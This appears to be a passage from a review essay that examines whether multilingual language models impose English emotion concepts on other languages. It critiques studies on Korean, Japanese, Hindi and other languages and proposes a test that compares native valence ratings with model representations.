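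The results support a weaker conclusion, that multilingual training makes languages more alike. A language-neutral space would also bring Japanese closer to English, as well as to Spanish, but the study reports no comparisons between two non-English languages. English emotions may keep their arrangement in XLM-R because Facebook researchers developed both that model and the English encoder using similar methods, while other groups made the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese encoders. Translation also removed some distinctions before any model processed the phrases, reducing the 271 English emotions to 210 in Chinese.

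The study then tested whether multilingual encoders reflect a known cultural difference. Psychologists have found that Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people do, and that shame is more acceptable in Japan. As expected, the encoders represented pride as slightly more pleasant in English than in Japanese, and shame as slightly less pleasant. Pride should also have been higher in arousal in English, but it was not. The study used one phrase per emotion in each language, so such small differences could easily be due to wording.

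GPT-3 showed no consistent preference for pride in English or shame in Japanese across six scenarios, such as receiving an award in front of coworkers. The test compared the total probability of a sentence like "I feel proud" between the two languages, but that total also depends on how many tokens the sentence takes in each language, so the comparison could have hidden a real difference. Comparing pride with shame within each language first would have been better.

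GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 19 questions about situations that people react to differently across cultures, such as guests keeping their shoes on in your home. The prompts were either in English with a sentence such as "You live in Japan", or in the local language without it. Two volunteers per language rated how closely the answers matched what a native speaker would say. Chinese and Japanese answers were rated less appropriate when the prompt was in those languages.

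The paper's main example shows how translation can affect such a test. GPT-4 answered "nervous and anxious" when asked in English how someone living in Japan would feel about confronting a friend at the friend's home. When asked in Japanese, it said the experience would be fun and exciting. But the Japanese word used for "confronting" can also mean competing, so GPT-4 may have been describing a friendly game.

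### English and Korean speakers compared with two models

Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, asked people and models to rate the similarity of pairs of emotions on a scale from 0 to 100. The 57 emotions formed 1,596 pairs. The study recruited 839 English speakers and 369 Korean speakers, and each pair received an average of about 16 English and 14 Korean ratings. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each rated the pairs ten times in both languages.

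The two groups' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72. The models' ratings correlated with them as follows:

| Model and prompt language | With English speakers | With Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.5, English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5, Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Even when prompted in Korean, both models matched English speakers better than Korean speakers. Each model's ratings in the two languages correlated at 0.90 or more, well above the correlation of 0.72 between the two groups of speakers. The models appear to share too much between English and Korean.

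However, noise in the Korean ratings could produce much of this pattern. Suppose that, with unlimited participants, the two groups' ratings would correlate at 0.92. Suppose also that the measured English averages correlate at 0.95 with those ideal ratings, and the measured Korean averages at only 0.82. The measured correlation between the groups would then be

0.92 × 0.95 × 0.82 ≈ 0.72

A model that reproduced the ideal Korean ratings perfectly would correlate at 0.82 with the measured Korean ratings and at 0.92 × 0.95, or 0.87, with the English ones. It would seem to follow English speakers even though its ratings matched the Korean ideal exactly. The real models' correlations with Korean speakers are lower than 0.82, so these assumed values don't explain the whole gap.

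The Korean ratings may be noisy. Korean speakers gave moderate similarity ratings both to unlike pairs, such as boredom and horror, and to some pairs that English speakers considered very similar, such as guilt and shame. This may be a real cultural difference, as Kwon and colleagues believe, but careless answers also pull averages towards the middle of the scale. Comparing two random halves of the Korean speakers would show how reliable the ratings are.

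The models also adapted to Korean more than the correlations suggest. The researchers predicted each model's ratings from both groups' ratings at once. Changing the prompts from English to Korean raised the weight on the Korean ratings from 0.14 to 0.37 for GPT-4o and from 0.12 to 0.44 for Claude. The weight on the English ratings remained larger, but the models' answers evidently contain something specific to Korean.

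Kwon and colleagues selected the 57 emotions in English and then translated them, so the study could not include emotions named only in Korean. They plan to add such emotions and to test models trained mainly on Korean.

### Reactions to the same event in different countries

People in different cultures can also feel differently about the same event. *CULEMO* asked people in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico how they would feel in 400 situations, such as failing to tip a waiter. The researchers translated the questions first, and then at least five native speakers in each country labelled them, choosing among joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral.

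Depending on the pair of countries, majority labels agreed on 29% to 55% of the situations. Much of this variation comes from how often people chose "neutral", which was the majority label for 87% of situations in Germany and 58% in the Emirates. If the two countries' labels were unrelated, both would be neutral in about 50% of situations (0.87 × 0.58), so their 55% agreement is hardly above chance.

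The German labels also make the models' scores hard to interpret. The best model reached 72% on German, but always answering "neutral" would have scored 87%. The models may have misclassified German feelings, or being asked about feelings may have led them to name an emotion. The German annotators may also have used "neutral" more freely than the other annotators.

People's labels differed between countries in all seven examples that the paper prints, while GPT-4 gave the same answer for every country in six of them. In the example about a tip, it predicted guilt for every country, although people in Germany and the Emirates were neutral. According to the paper's tables, naming the country in the prompt made little difference. The text reports a gain of 21 points for GPT-4 in Hindi, but the tables show 40% with the country's name and 41% without it.

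Tests published in 2026 cover somewhat newer models. For *Tears or Cheers?*, native speakers of seven languages labelled each translated scenario with one of 14 emotions. The benchmark includes only scenarios where language models had predicted different emotions for different languages, so it leaves out cultural differences that those models missed completely.

In English, the models spread their answers across broad types of emotion much as people did. In Japanese text, they chose unpleasant, low-arousal emotions (sadness and embarrassment) about 20 percentage points less often than people did. Applying English-speaking norms to Japanese would likely produce this gap, but misreading the Japanese text could also produce it.

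The same study found that Gemma 3 27B scored 44% on Japanese scenarios with pictures when the instructions were in English, 39% when they were in Arabic, and 30% when they were in Japanese. The researchers suggest that models may reason through English, but that doesn't explain why Arabic instructions also led to better scores than Japanese ones. Gemma may simply have trouble with the Japanese instructions.

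*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) more directly challenges the idea that models follow English-speaking norms. It starts from a survey in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. Latin Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that bring people together, such as friendliness and guilt, while European Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that assert independence, such as pride and anger.

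Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, then answered the survey as a member of each group. All six expressed the first kind more strongly in both roles, so they were wrong about European Americans, the group whose norms we would expect them to know best. Training models to be friendly assistants might cause this.

Each model gained a point for every human pattern it reproduced and lost one for every pattern it reversed. When prompted in Spanish to play Latin Americans, the six models scored between 1 and 4. All six scored higher with English prompts, between 2 and 6, perhaps because they have seen more explicit descriptions of cultural differences in English. But playing a Latin American in English draws on knowledge about Latin Americans, which may be separate from how a model represents emotion in Spanish text.

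### Why translated material cannot reveal imposed meaning

This matters for transfer experiments on words such as the Hindi *lajja*. Dictionaries often translate it as "shame", but it also covers modesty and a sense of propriety, and Hindi literature can treat it as a virtue.

Suppose three numbers describe the meaning of such a word: how pleasant the feeling is, how much it concerns other people's opinions, and how much it expresses modesty. Let "shame" be (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and let *lajja*, as Hindi writers use it, be (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each has length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Now compare two models:

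- Model A has learned how Hindi writers use *lajja*, so its cosine between the two words is 0.36.
- Model B treats *lajja* as another word for "shame", so its cosine is 1.

A researcher who wants a Hindi shame direction might translate English stories about shame, such as one about an employee caught stealing. Being caught stealing is unpleasant and involves other people's opinions in any language, so both models could represent the Hindi version as roughly (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The English and Hindi directions would then have a cosine of nearly 1 in both models, and an English probe would transfer to Hindi equally well in each.

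The models would differ on a passage from a Hindi novel that praises a character's *lajja*. A probe that takes the dot product with the English shame direction would give 0.36 in Model A and 1 in Model B. If the researcher had labelled the passage "shame", the dictionary translation, transfer would look better in Model B even though it represents *lajja* incorrectly.

Translated word lists, like those Laurent and colleagues used for steering, have the same problem, because they would count *lajja* as unpleasant whatever Hindi speakers think of it.

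Some of the transfer studies are based partly on native material. Reichman and colleagues tested stories written in Hindi but took their emotion subspace from English sentences, so the subspace could miss directions that matter only in Hindi. Wu and colleagues used word associations from Chinese speakers but started from an English list of emotions.

A model like B could arise if its middle layers work in a latent English form, or if much of its Hindi training text was translated from English. Evidence about only one of these causes would therefore not settle whether a model imposes English meanings.

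### A shared core with language-specific detail

Shared representations need not erase such differences. Model A could use one valence direction for both languages and still place *lajja* and "shame" at different points along it. Human languages seem to work similarly. Jackson and colleagues found that valence organizes emotion words almost everywhere, yet some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love, which suggests that their speakers see pity as more positive, or love as more negative, than English speakers do. A shared valence direction therefore doesn't show whether a model has represented each language's meanings accurately or imposed English ones.

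There is some evidence that models keep language-specific detail. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, studied models trained only on Korean and English. They took emotion adjectives from a hand-built vocabulary that marks words with no single-word translation, 19 in Korean and 27 in English, and measured how similar each adjective was to the closest word in the other language. If the models forced every emotion word into the other language's vocabulary, untranslatable words should have had neighbors as close as those of translatable words.

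The untranslatable words tended to have weaker matches, both for Korean words (in 94% of 4,000 variants of the analysis) and for English words (in 97%). A classifier using these similarities flagged 18 of the 19 Korean words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but it also flagged a fair number of translatable words. The variants come from only five models and reuse the same few untranslatable words, so they are much weaker evidence than 4,000 independent tests would be. The weaker matches may also arise because untranslatable words are rarer and models represent rare words less precisely. The hidden states came from the first and last few layers, so the results don't show whether the middle layers, where a shared representation might be strongest, keep this detail.

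A weak match shows that a model distinguishes a word from its nearest translation, but not that it has learned what native speakers mean by it. To test that, researchers could use pairs of translated words that people in the two languages rate differently. For each pair, they would compute two differences:

human difference = Hindi speakers' rating of the Hindi word − English speakers' rating of the English word

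model difference = Hindi word's score on the valence direction − English word's score

The two differences should correlate across many pairs if the model has learned native meanings, and be unrelated if it has imposed English ones. A fixed offset between the languages would not affect the correlation, and the shared core would largely cancel out. The valence direction should come from other words, preferably ones that both groups rate alike. Differences between noisy ratings are even noisier, so the test would need hundreds of pairs and an estimate of how reliable the ratings are in each language. Researchers could already try it in English and Chinese, which both have large sets of native valence ratings.

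Valence ratings would miss differences in social meaning, such as modesty, so speakers would also have to rate each word's social meaning. The word list should start from each language's own vocabulary, and the models should be given the words in sentences by native writers. Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, show that native text can reveal such differences. In models trained on Wikipedia articles in 35 languages, abstract meanings varied more between languages than concrete ones did.

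That study also used English essays by 38,500 people with different native languages. Similar essays about emotional events could help separate language from culture, which most of the studies above treat as the same thing. If a model's emotion representations differed between English essays by Hindi speakers and by Americans, the language of the text could not be the reason, although researchers would still have to rule out differences in fluency and topic.
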